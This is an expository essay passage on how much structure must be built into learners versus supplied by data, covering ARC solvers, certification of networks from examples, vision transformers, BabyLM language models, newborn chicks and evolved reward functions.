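- symmetry, so that the network treats a puzzle the same way if someone recolours, rotates or flips it, or changes the order of the examples;
- operations suited to grids, such as shifting everything by one cell, or carrying the highest value so far along a row;
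- separate storage for each kind of information, such as facts about colours, about rows, or about colours and directions together.

One puzzle shows how much the storage can help. The solver has to colour boxes according to whether they are above, below, left or right of the centre. After training, only four of the network's 18 stores still held information, and one of them contained a table matching colours with directions. The network learned the table's entries from the puzzle, but its designers had already provided a place for such a table.

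A U-Net, a standard image network, solved only 0.75% of the same evaluation puzzles when trained on the same data. This suggests that the special design matters a great deal, although the two systems also minimized different quantities. Liao and Gu's comparison also includes a brute-force search through hand-written grid operations, which solved 40% of a different, private test set without learning anything.

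The Tiny Recursive Model gets its structure in other ways. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) trained a two-layer network that improves an answer over many cycles. In each cycle, the network updates a scratchpad six times and then updates its current answer. Training corrects the network after every three cycles.

| Learner and task | Parameters | Training data | Altered versions of each example | Score |
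|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC, ARC-AGI-1 | 76,000 | the puzzle itself | none | 20% |
| Tiny Recursive Model without attention, Sudoku | 5 million | 1,000 puzzles | 1,000 | 87.4% |
| The same with attention, Sudoku | 7 million | 1,000 puzzles | 1,000 | 74.7% |
| Without attention, mazes | 19 million | 1,000 mazes | 8 | 0% |
| With attention, mazes | 7 million | 1,000 mazes | 8 | 85.3% |
| With attention, ARC-AGI-1 | 7 million | ARC puzzles and 160 related ones | 1,000 | 44.6% |
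| With attention, ARC-AGI-2 (harder) | 7 million | ARC puzzles and 160 related ones | 1,000 | 7.8% |

Shuffling the 1,000 Sudoku puzzles within the rules of Sudoku turns them into a million. The person writing the shuffling code has to know which changes keep a puzzle valid, so the shuffled puzzles contain knowledge that isn't explicit in the original 1,000. For ARC puzzles, the changes include recolouring, rotation and reflection. These are largely the symmetries that Liao and Gu built into CompressARC's architecture, so the same knowledge can enter through the data instead.

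Jolicoeur-Martineau also gave each altered version of an ARC puzzle its own learned label and took the most common answer across 1,000 versions. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) links the model's strong results to heavy alteration of the data, repeated correction during training, and voting.

The choice of layers matters as much here as the mask did for logic, because a bias that helps with one kind of rule can make another unlearnable in practice. The version without attention has a separate weight for each pair of positions, which suits a 9 × 9 grid with fixed rows, columns and boxes. It did better at Sudoku than the version with attention, but it solved no mazes.

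At 32 bits each, the "tiny" network's five million parameters take 160 million bits, while listing the solutions to the 1,000 original Sudoku puzzles would take about 257,000. The network is large enough to memorize those solutions many times over, so its size alone can't explain why it generalizes. Doubling the number of layers while keeping computation about the same lowered the Sudoku score to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects overfitting but says she has no theory to support this.

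When the Tiny Recursive Model appeared, it scored higher on ARC than several much larger language models, but lower than the best ones. Jolicoeur-Martineau lists a score of 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1 for xAI's Grok 4. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *Claude Opus 5*, reports 97.5% for that newer model, which Anthropic trained on a vast amount of data. The test sets are not identical, but the gap between 97.5% and the Tiny Recursive Model's 44.6% is far too large for that to explain. Small specialized networks show that a system with the right structure can learn a lot from little data, but not that this is the best way to get a high score.

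### How to tell whether a network has learned the rule

A high score on random examples is weak evidence that a system has learned a general rule, as with the adders that ignore long carries. A better test is to use inputs longer than those in training. Zhechev and Walas's cellular adders got at least 98% of the output bits right on 8-bit numbers after training on numbers of up to three bits, but did worse when the training numbers had at most two. Zhechev and Walas suggest this is because three bits is the shortest length with a middle position, where a carry has to come in and go out.

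Even then, the network may have learned the rule only under certain conditions. The same kind of adder gives its answer after 64 to 128 updates of the grid. When Zhechev and Walas let four such adders keep running, three had lost most of their correct answers by update 256.

Rare cases need deliberate testing. Papazov and colleagues note that the Neural GPU, a network from 2015, handled random binary numbers 100 times longer than those in its training but failed on long carries. They therefore also test numbers made of one repeated digit, such as all nines. Zhechev and Walas examined the network's internal workings by switching off one of the 16 values that each cell stores. Afterward, 90% of the sums without a carry were still correct, compared with 18% of those where a carry passed through three or more bits. This is good evidence that the network has a mechanism for carrying, although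 only ten of the test sums had no carry.

No reasonable number of examples can prove that a network is always right, unless something else is known about it. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, ask how many labelled examples would rule out every wrong function that a given design can compute. Their proof is short:

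1. Take a circuit of threshold units that computes the right function, and pick t of its inputs. These inputs can form 2ᵗ patterns.
2. For each pattern, add one unit that detects it and forces a fixed answer, chosen so that it is sometimes wrong. The new circuit makes mistakes only on inputs that contain its own pattern.
3. No two of these faulty circuits make a mistake on the same input, so each example can expose at most one of them.
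4. Ruling them all out therefore takes at least 2ᵗ examples.

With t = 64, that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ examples. They prove a similar result for transformers, where one extra attention head and six extra numbers at each position are enough. The original, smaller design may include functions that a modest number of examples can certify. Certification requires so many examples because the design is allowed slightly more room.

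The theorem counts every function that the design can compute, however unlikely training is to produce it. A learner with a strong bias towards simple rules might almost never learn such a faulty circuit. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave that question open, but they trained 150 transformers at each of three sizes to check binary sums. They continued testing only the models that had passed every training and validation check, each of which used up to 20,000 pairs of numbers.

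| Length of the numbers | Models with errors on new pairs, out of 150 | Median errors in a faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1 | 2 |
| 10 bits | 10 | 5 |
| 12 bits | 44 | 15.5 |

At 12 bits, a typical faulty model was wrong about once in every four million cases, on a test set of about 59 million. At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty models failed on the same case. Ten well-chosen examples would expose all of them, but random sampling would require about three million cases, or 96% of the test set, for a 95% chance of catching all ten.

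An error rate of one in four million is good enough for many purposes, and certifying a fixed error rate takes far fewer examples. Showing perfect correctness requires another kind of evidence. Papazov and colleagues proved that no general method can determine a test length that is always sufficient for procedures like theirs, so they extracted explicit step-by-step rules from their trained networks and proved that these rules work for inputs of any length. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, wrote the proofs, and the researchers checked them. Applying the proofs to the networks themselves requires assuming that the internal state never drifts far enough to change an action, which the researchers have tested only on a finite number of runs.

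## When data can replace built-in structure

A designer who doesn't know what structure a task needs can often collect more examples instead. The mask used to teach a transformer to multiply two inputs would probably have been unnecessary if the training data had included the missing cases. Researchers can measure how much data it takes to replace a given piece of structure.

They train two learners on growing amounts of data, one with more structure built in than the other, and look for the point where their error curves cross. Suppose the errors after n examples are

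more structure: 0.10 + 10/√n

less structure: 0.04 + 40/√n

| Examples | Error with more structure | Error with less structure |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20% | 44% |
| 250,000 | 12% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 11% | 8% |
| 100,000,000 | 10.1% | 4.4% |

With 10,000 examples, the extra structure more than halves the error. Beyond 250,000, it increases the error, because it excludes part of the truth and leaves an error of 10% that no amount of data can remove. If the structure were exactly right, both learners would approach the same 4% error and their curves would never cross. Data could still replace the structure, but the less structured learner would need 16 times as many examples to reach any given error. A crossing therefore suggests that the structure was partly wrong, but doesn't prove it, because the two learners may also differ in size or in how well they were trained.

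### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

The best-known example of data replacing built-in structure comes from image recognition. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, treats them much like the words of a sentence, and has to learn from examples most of the structure that convolution builds in.

Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) and compared it with ResNets, a family of convolutional networks. They trained the models on ImageNet, with about 1.3 million images; a larger version with 14 million; and a private Google collection with 300 million. After training on the smallest set, vision transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of the same size, according to *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023). The transformers came in three sizes,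 and the middle one did worse than the smallest when trained on this set. After training on 300 million images, the best transformer scored 88.6% on the ImageNet test, and the best ResNet scored 87.5%. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

Later work showed that the original crossing point depended partly on the training recipes of 2020. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) describes how Hugo Touvron and colleagues set out to show that transformers don't need such large collections. The largest version of their transformer, DeiT, reached 81.8% accuracy with ImageNet alone, compared with 77.9% for the original transformer of the same size. The improvement came mostly from a better training recipe that altered the images heavily, which supplies knowledge through the data much as shuffling the Sudoku puzzles did. One version of DeiT also learned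 from a convolutional network's answers, so it could pick up some of that network's bias. ResNets improved with modern training too, and came close to the accuracy of transformers trained on far more data.

Adding some structure back to a transformer lets it overtake convolutional networks with less data. In *Towards Flexible Inductive Bias via Progressive Reparameterization Scheduling* (2022), ResNets did best with 1% of the training images. A transformer with added convolutional layers passed the smallest ResNet at 5%, and transformers with less built-in structure needed more. However, the study ranks the strength of each design's bias by where this crossing occurs, so the ranking isn't independent evidence that stronger bias causes earlier crossings. *ViTAEv2* (2022) also builds convolution-like structure into a transformer to reduce the data and training time it needs. Researchers with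 a million images still have good reason to add such structure, and the case for leaving it out is strongest for those with hundreds of millions.

### Sutton's bitter lesson and Marcus's list

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" generalizes from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, he argues, researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first, but progress slowed, and a method based on search or learning eventually overtook theirs by using far more computation. Sutton expects this to keep happening because computation keeps getting cheaper. He would still build in general methods that can discover the world's complexity, but not what people have already discovered.

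Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued the opposite in his 2018 paper *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Marcus pointed out that its programmers had built in its method for searching through possible moves. He also listed ten kinds of machinery that he thought a learner should start with. They include representations of objects, a notion of causality, and operations over variables, which let a rule such as "double x" apply to numbers the learner has never seen.

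Marcus and Sutton agree more than they seem to. Both would build in tree search, which Marcus considers innate structure and Sutton considers a general method. They disagree about things like objects and causality, which Sutton would leave to learning.

The evidence of 2026 favours Sutton on what learning can achieve. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and GPT-6 Astra produced proofs about procedures for inputs of any length. Both results would be hard to explain if the systems had nothing like operations over variables. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, neither system started with the items on Marcus's list built in.

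But both learned from vast amounts of data. Large language models are usually trained on trillions of words, according to Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, estimate that language models need 100,000 to a million times as much data as people to reach human-level performance. If a child hears 100 million words, a model would need at least 10 trillion. Companies rarely publish the totals for their strongest systems, so outsiders usually can't calculate the ratio for a particular model. Marcus could still be right that children learn quickly because of innate machinery, even if a system with enough data can do without it.

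### Giving a network a bias towards simple grammars

Language is the usual test of whether data can replace built-in structure, because children learn it from so few words. Bazin and colleagues summarize the linguist Noam Chomsky's "poverty of the stimulus" argument. The sentences a child hears fit infinitely many grammars, yet children consistently arrive at the same complex rules. Chomsky inferred that children have innate constraints specific to language.

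McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried giving such a bias to an ordinary network. They began with a prior over formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. One example is "one or more copies of AB", which gives AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The prior gives higher probability to rules that combine fewer basic operations. They then transferred it to the network with MAML, the search for good starting weights:

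1. Draw a language at random from the prior.
2. Train a copy of the network briefly on some of its strings, and test the copy on others.
3. Adjust the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would do better on that test.
4. Repeat with another language, 25,000 times in all.

McCoy and Griffiths tested the result on 56 formal languages. An ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian learner that reasons explicitly with such rules. The network with the new starting weights needed almost as few examples as the Bayesian learner. It took at most five minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took up to seven days.

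They then trained it on 8.6 million words that parents had spoken to children. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

| Model | Perplexity on new sentences |
|---|---|
| Word statistics based on short sequences | 24.4 |
| Ordinary network | 19.75 |
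| Best earlier network, a transformer | 19.69 |
| Network with the transferred bias | 19.66 |

With 8.6 million words of training text, the transferred bias saves less than 0.007 bits per word over the ordinary network, so the data had replaced nearly all of its benefit. The bias helped more when there was less data. In a 2023 preprint of the same title, the largest gain was in a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text, about 270,000 words. The bias lowered that network's perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2, which saved about 0.16 bits per word.

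However, large networks trained on very little text hardly benefited, so the gain did not always grow as the data shrank. The networks' weights had been shaped by languages of at most ten symbols, and McCoy and Griffiths suspect that a network needs a certain amount of English to adapt them to a vocabulary of 17,000 words. If they are right, a network can need data before its built-in structure becomes useful.

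The bias also helped most where it matched the test. With the full text, the network with the bias usually did better than the ordinary network on deeply repeated structures, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". When McCoy and Griffiths left out the tests of repetition, it scored 0.731 on one set of sentences, and the ordinary network scored 0.733.

### Whether the network received a prior

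In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) deny that McCoy and Griffiths's procedure transfers a prior. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data throughout learning. McCoy and Griffiths changed only the network's starting weights and then trained it to fit its examples in the normal way.

Well and colleagues trained one of the 40 published networks for 55 passes through the data instead of the original 6 to 15. It began to overfit. Its error on the training strings kept falling while its error on new strings rose, most clearly where few test strings had appeared in training. The researchers also objected to the original score, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings in each language. In one language, every string has some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples with at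 most 16 As, the network had a perfect score, but it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 As. With 100,000 examples, the limit was only 45. The Bayesian learner had found the exact rule, which works for any number of As.

This is a strong objection to calling the result a prior and to claiming that the network generalizes like a Bayesian learner. It is a weaker objection to the idea that the network gained a useful inductive bias, because starting weights can contain one, and counting to 38 after seeing at most 16 is real generalization. But a bias that is only in the starting weights can fade during training, as it did when Ma and colleagues put their mask's pattern there.

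In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025), Michael Goodale and colleagues offer a different account of what the network gained. They found that training on a single well-chosen formal language could help as much as training on 5,000. This suggests that the network picks up a few reusable parts, such as a counter, rather than a probability distribution over languages, since it could learn little about a distribution from one sample. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly proposes that most of the network stores such parts, while the weights near the output select and recombine them for each new task.

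### Learning brackets before English

Hu and colleagues found a bias that remained useful even with much more training text. They trained transformers on strings of brackets before training them on any English, a step they call pre-pretraining. In the simplest kinds of string, the brackets nest, as in ([{}]). In another kind, every bracket still has a partner, but the pairs may cross, as in ([{])}. Phrases in sentences mostly nest too, and some languages have grammatical links that cross.

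They predicted that a useful artificial language would need hierarchical structure and rules that a transformer can learn well enough to handle strings longer than those it trained on. A language of crossing brackets meets both conditions, while one that repeats a string, such as 123123, meets neither.

The first experiments used a network of 160 million parameters and about 665 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. About 30 million tokens of crossing brackets gave the best results, and training on more reduced the benefit. Training on repeated or random strings made the network worse at English. Brackets also helped more than the same amount of extra English training, so the gain didn't come simply from more training.

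A billion-parameter network trained only on English used 1.63 billion tokens. A network of the same size trained first on brackets reached the same error after 1.10 billion tokens, including the brackets, a saving of 33%. Hu and colleagues calculate that each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of English. Strings that copied the short-range statistics of the brackets without following the rule helped less, so the rule itself mattered. After the English training, the network still relied heavily on attention heads it had developed for brackets. It did worse on some tests of grammar.

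A program that generates such strings needs only a few lines, so this bias has a very short description, yet it replaced about 530 million tokens. Hu and colleagues tried four artificial languages at four lengths of training. Specifying one of the 16 combinations adds only four bits to the description, though they had to train a network on English to evaluate each one.

### Ten million to 100 million words

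Even 1.10 billion tokens is about ten times what a child hears. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, limits entrants' training data to 10 million or 100 million words. Bazin and colleagues reviewed its winners and several related studies, and found that the models generally still score below humans on grammar tests. The usual test presents a model with two nearly identical sentences, and the model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one.

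More childlike data has not closed the gap. Replacing encyclopedia text with speech to children had mixed effects, and arranging sentences by hand from simple to complex didn't reliably help. Better training methods did help. The 2024 winner combined learning to predict words from only the preceding words with learning to predict them from the words on both sides. Both 2025 winners built on that design and made the network practise easily predicted words less often. These methods are also built-in structure, although nothing in them is specific to grammar.

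*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a fourth contest with the same two limits and a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese. The new track should give some idea of whether methods refined on English work as well in other languages.

*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that because BabyLM models train on so little text, their inductive bias dominates what they learn. A high score would therefore show that some bias without explicit grammar is enough to learn language, but not that little has to be built in. Such a result would count against Chomsky's claim that the constraints must be specific to language, while leaving open how strong they have to be.

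### Newborn chicks and networks with the same view

Experimenters can control nearly everything a chick sees. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University raises newly hatched chicks in chambers where the only object is a virtual one, shown on a screen from a limited range of angles. The researchers later show that object from new angles beside an unfamiliar one and measure which one the chick spends more time near. Chicks can recognize the object from angles they have never seen.

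In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine, recorded what a simulated chick would see as it moved around, and trained vision transformers on those images. The transformers also learned to recognize the object from new angles. The researchers concluded that transformers need no more visual data than newborn brains do. Their laboratory had earlier reached the same conclusion about convolutional networks.

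The experiment is good evidence that a generic architecture doesn't always need millions of images, but weaker evidence that almost nothing was built in. The training rule pushed the network to represent images close together in time in similar ways, which amounts to assuming that an object in view a moment ago is probably still there. Marcus's list of ten items includes continuity in space and time, so the training rule supplied something like one of them.

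The test also gave the networks help that the chicks didn't have. To find out what a network had learned, the researchers trained a simple classifier on its output, using labelled images. A chick gets no labels and has to approach the right screen by itself, which it can do because chicks innately tend to follow the first conspicuous object they see.

The amount of data the two have had is also hard to compare. Unlike a chick, a network can go through the same recorded images many times. But a chick's visual system has already developed in the egg, partly through spontaneous activity, before the chick sees its first image. Recognizing one object in an almost empty chamber is also a narrow task, so the result may not extend to scenes with many objects.

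### Can one bias suit both language and arithmetic?

If data can only partly replace structure, a designer needs to know whether structure that helps with one task will hurt another. Teney and colleagues addressed this question with tuned transformers, in which curves replaced two fixed functions, one in the feedforward layers and one in attention. Each curve consisted of straight segments, typically joined at 122 adjustable points.

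To keep the curves from merely fitting one network's weights, Teney and colleagues trained several networks at once, eight for the algorithmic tasks, with the same curves but different random starting weights. They used most of the training data to adjust the weights and held back a portion, such as a fifth, to adjust the curves.

At eight bits per point, a curve takes under 1,000 bits, far less than the network's weights. Yet on some tasks it had benefits beyond faster learning. Ordinary transformers fitted all their training examples of nested arithmetic but still got some new ones wrong. Tuned curves fixed this, and they made learning much more reliable on tasks where an ordinary transformer's accuracy and speed depended heavily on the random seed. On some tasks the tuned networks also stayed accurate at smaller sizes.

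Language left much less room for improvement. Teney and colleagues compared 12 network sizes on a collection of simple children's stories. The change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.1 percentage points to a gain of 2.4, and the advantage was larger early in training than later. Changing the attention function didn't help, which suggests that the standard one is already close to the best of its kind for language. The benefit was somewhat larger for computer code than for English.

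The standard transformer's bias therefore suits language well and arithmetic poorly. But swapping curves among the language and code datasets made little difference to performance, even when the comparison included curves tuned on nested arithmetic. A wide range of curves seems to work for language, so a design might be better at algorithms without being much worse at language. However, Teney and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are tiny by current standards and that the effects may vanish with more data.

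### How these comparisons mislead

Two learners described as having the same amount of data often have different amounts. Bazin and colleagues point out that the 2025 BabyLM winner in the 100-million-word track went through its text ten times, so it processed a billion words. The organizers have defended repetition by arguing that people can return to their memories of language, but Bazin and colleagues find no justification for treating repetition and remembering as equivalent. Comparing the network with a child is also unfair to the network, because a child sees what people are pointing at and can ask questions.

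The kind of data differs too. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the first BabyLM training text was the kind a child might encounter. Only about 10% of the 2024 winner's text was speech to children. *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, another comment on McCoy and Griffiths, objects that earlier attempts to show human-like learning without language-specific priors all gave the models more data and easier tasks than children have.

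Even a carefully matched experiment can give one side extra information. In one of Teney and colleagues' tests, networks had to copy sequences longer than those they had trained on. The tuned networks' weights were trained on sequences of up to ten symbols, but their curves had already been tuned on sequences of up to 15. The improvement on sequences of 16 to 20 shows that the curves can store a useful bias for length, but not that a network could have found that bias from the shorter sequences alone.

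Designers who know the task can also build in the answer without meaning to. McCoy and Griffiths included repetition among their basic operations because human languages use it. When they removed that operation from the prior, the network did worse on average at repeated structures in English. They also tried transformers but settled on an older kind of network because the prior's bias transferred to it better. Hu and colleagues chose brackets because they already knew that sentences have nested structure. These choices are legitimate, but a system that benefits from them hasn't discovered the structure of language from data alone.

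Unequal tuning can have just as large an effect. If researchers spend months tuning a new design but run the old one with its original settings, the new design's advantage may come mostly from the tuning. The ResNets that caught up after better training are an example. To avoid this problem, Teney and colleagues tune the ordinary transformer's settings first, then use the same settings for their own version.

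Pretraining data is the easiest to overlook when counting how much data a system needed. A vision transformer that learns a new category from ten photographs may have already been trained on 300 million others. McCoy and Griffiths' network learned English from 8.6 million words, but that figure excludes its 25,000 training episodes on artificial languages. Hu and colleagues give a more complete count by including the bracket tokens used in pretraining. CompressARC has no pretraining to count because it starts each puzzle from random weights, although its designers had used other puzzles to improve it.

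A comparison of the total data and computation used by two methods should include pretraining. But to measure how much a learner must have at the start, one should use the description length of its starting weights, however much data it took to find them. For McCoy and Griffiths' network, as for MicroAdder, a short program and a random seed are enough to reproduce the weights, but only by repeating all of the earlier training.

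## What must be built in before a learner can form objectives

A learner can get most of its knowledge of the world from data, but data alone don't determine which outcomes it should pursue. Before it can form an objective, something must already rate outcomes or select between learners. In some experiments, this starting point is just a few numbers attached to a few sensory cues, but it works only with learning machinery that takes far more bits to describe.

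"Goal" can refer to an inherited reward, a learned objective, or a goal that people set for themselves. For example, a child finds sugar rewarding without being taught, so that part of the reward function is inherited. After a few visits to a bakery, the child may start pulling a parent towards it from two streets away. The genome contains nothing about bakeries, so reaching the bakery is a learned objective. Years later, the same person may decide to bake a wedding cake. This self-set goal has its own test of success, and the person can keep it even after giving up sugar.

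### Why data alone can't supply the first objective

Suppose a robot records what it sensed, what it did and what happened next at each of a million moments. Its designer is considering reward functions that give +1 or −1 to each of 20 possible outcomes, so there are 2²⁰ candidates, or about a million. The record rules out none of them because it contains no rewards, and adding a billion more moments would not change that. Every candidate R has an opposite, −R, which fits the record equally well and rewards every outcome that R penalizes.

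The record could instead show people making choices. A learner might then infer that people want food, but it would still need a reason to act on this, whether by copying them, helping them or doing something else. Language models get this reason from their designers. In pretraining, the designers' rule rewards the model for assigning a high probability to the next word in a text, and the text contains the goals of the people who wrote it. Many companies then train a reward model on people's ratings of answers. This reward function is learned, but its content comes from the raters.

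An organism that never learns doesn't need a reward function, because selection between organisms can shape its behavior on its own. But one that learns during its life needs feedback much sooner than death or reproduction can supply it. Nolfi and Floreano (1999) point out in *Learning and evolution* that the senses provide a huge amount of information, but that it indicates only very indirectly how well an individual is doing. Evolution may be able to turn some of that information into a signal for learning.

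### Agents that inherit an evaluator

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. They simulated a world of plants, predators, trees and walls, and gave each agent two small neural networks. The evaluation network scores how good the agent's current situation is, and its weights never change during the agent's life. The action network chooses where to move. The genome sets this network's starting weights, and learning then changes them. Mitchell and Forrest (1993) describe the design clearly in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*.

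The learning signal at time t is

r = E(xₜ) − E(xₜ₋₁)

where E is the evaluator and x is what the agent senses. If the evaluation has gone up, the agent becomes more likely to repeat its last action in a similar situation. If it has gone down, the action becomes less likely.

Agents that find food and avoid predators live long enough to reproduce, and their offspring inherit both sets of weights with some mutations. No separate fitness function is used to select them. An agent whose evaluator rewards moving away from food will learn to do so, and a more effective learning rule will make it starve sooner.

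*Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) reconstructs a world of this kind and gives each agent 28 inputs. Twenty-four of them measure how close the nearest object of each of six types is in each of four directions, and the rest include health and energy. A plant four squares away gives an input of 0.5, which rises to 0.67 at three squares and 1 when the plant is adjacent. A single positive weight on that input is therefore enough to reward every step towards the plant.

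In the original experiment, populations with both learning and evolution survived longest. Those with learning alone lasted almost as long, and those with evolution alone died out much sooner. The original paper gave no statistical tests and too few details to repeat the experiment exactly, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran their own, with 4,000 trials of each version. They also tried replacing both networks with decision lists, which are ordered if-then rules with soft boundaries that learning can adjust.

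| Version | Average survival, neural networks | Average survival, decision lists |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 steps | 1,277 steps |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | not tested |

Agents that moved at random lasted 864 steps. Adding evolution to the neural learners gained 61 steps, while switching to decision lists gained 202. The form of the learner therefore mattered more than inheritance in this experiment.

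However, the experiment is not a good measure of how much an inherited evaluator helps. Trials stopped after 2,000 steps, when 12% of the neural populations with both learning and evolution were still alive, which gave evolution little time to improve anything. Agents that inherit the evaluator also inherit starting actions, so a better comparison would let them inherit the evaluator but begin life with random actions. The success of learning alone is also less surprising than it seems. Each weight in a random evaluator has an even chance of having the right sign, so many agents will be attracted to food by luck.

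In Ackley and Littman's long runs, the genes for valuing food at first varied little across the population, while the genes for approaching it varied more. Later the pattern reversed, which Mitchell and Forrest describe as a version of the Baldwin effect. Once agents approach food from birth, selection pressure to preserve an evaluator that teaches them to do so is weaker. Ackley and Littman described a related effect, shielding, in which good inherited actions protect a badly adapted learning system from selection. A faulty evaluator can then spread without doing visible harm until the agents have to learn something new.

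### How many bits an evaluator can save

An evaluator can take far fewer bits to specify than the behaviour it produces. Suppose it assigns a four-bit weight to each of eight sensory cues, for a total of 32 bits. If the behaviour requires a network of 10,000 weights at the same precision, listing them takes 40,000 bits, or 1,250 times as many. These numbers are invented, but they show why a small genome might specify an evaluator and leave the behaviour to be learned.

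They also leave out several requirements. If the eight cues come from 1,000 sensory channels, specifying which eight takes about another 64 bits. The learner also needs a learning rule and enough experience to find good weights, including experience of mistakes that may kill it. A list of weights is rarely the shortest description of a behaviour, as the g-network experiments showed. A fair comparison is between the shortest description of the behaviour and the shortest description of the evaluator plus everything that learns from it.

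Inheriting only the evaluator would save little in Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's world. The evaluator has 28 weights and the action network has 56, so the number of inherited weights would fall from 84 to 28. The advantage becomes large when the behaviour is complicated but its results can be judged from a few cues. It is larger still when the right behaviour differs from one life to the next, because then no inherited action network would work for everyone.

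### Searching for the best reward

The obvious reward function for an evolved agent is fitness itself. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, found that other rewards can do better. They define the optimal reward for a given agent as

r* = the reward function r that maximizes the average of F(h)

where h is the full history of an agent that learns from r in an environment drawn at random, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. The average covers all the environments the agent might be born into. The agent never sees F, and evolution or a designer uses it only to choose r.

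The first test used a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Their locations changed between lifetimes but not within one. Eating relieved the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added one point of fitness. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After a drink, thirst had a 10% chance of returning at each step.

The agent learned by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the future reward from each action in each situation. With 36 squares, two states each of hunger and thirst, and six actions, it had to learn 864 estimates. The reward function had only four numbers, and Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 combinations of them. This was the best:

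| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The best reward function gave a hungry agent slightly less reward when it was also thirsty, although fitness didn't depend on water directly. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one had a penalty of this kind. Only a narrow range of penalties helped, and a difference of 0.04 worked best. When the reward for not being thirsty was much too high, agents stayed well hydrated but didn't eat often enough.

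In theory, Q-learning would eventually find the best behaviour without a penalty for thirst, because drinking affects later meals. But the agent lived for only 75,000 steps. The penalty gives it a useful signal before it has learned how water relates to eating, so the reward function supplies some knowledge as well as a preference. Specifying that knowledge takes little information, since picking one of 3,240 reward functions takes under 12 bits.

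The second test produced something like curiosity. Food was inside two closed boxes, and the agent had to open one and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent slightly more reward when a box was half open. Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives opening boxes for no immediate benefit, and they began eating efficiently as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward had to learn about boxes after the food appeared.

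These results are good evidence that the best reward can differ from the outcome it serves, and that it depends on the learner's abilities and lifespan. They are weaker evidence about how easily evolution would find such rewards, because Singh and colleagues tested every one of 3,240 reward functions and had already chosen hunger, thirst and the state of the boxes as the things a reward could depend on. Running each function for one lifetime would take 243 million steps in total, and they ran many lifetimes for each.

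### Cues the genome can specify and concepts it can't

All these evaluators respond to signals whose location is fixed before learning starts. Many human values seem to concern things people must first learn about, such as death, fairness or the welfare of a friend. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner (2022) argues that a genome can't directly attach a reward to such concepts.

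His argument depends on where a concept ends up in the brain. Cells in the retina are in predictable places, so a genome could wire a simple face detector to them and connect its output to reward. The concept of death forms later, from experience, and probably involves different neurons in different people. A designer who wants a neural network to value trees has the same difficulty. Before training, the designer can't write code that reads the network's concept of a tree, because nobody knows which units will represent it.

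The genome has ample room for a neuron's address, but the right address doesn't exist yet when the genome would have to specify it.

Turner points out that areas of the brain take on very different functions in people born blind. A built-in circuit that looked for the concept "person" a certain distance from the usual areas for edges and shapes would look in the wrong place in their brains, yet blind people care about others. This suggests that the circuit doesn't rely on concepts forming in roughly the same relative positions in everyone, but it doesn't rule out other ways of finding a concept. Turner allows for other ways, and after some revisions he put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events at 3%.

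A commenter on the post proposed that genomes solve the problem by "proxy matching", in which a crude innate circuit responds to something that usually accompanies the right object, and learning then builds a precise concept around it. For example, a newly hatched chick follows a large moving thing nearby, normally its mother, and later recognizes her in particular. But a chick that sees a human or a glider at the critical time may follow that instead. Turner replied that the first step uses only what the chick can see, so the genome never had to locate a learned concept.

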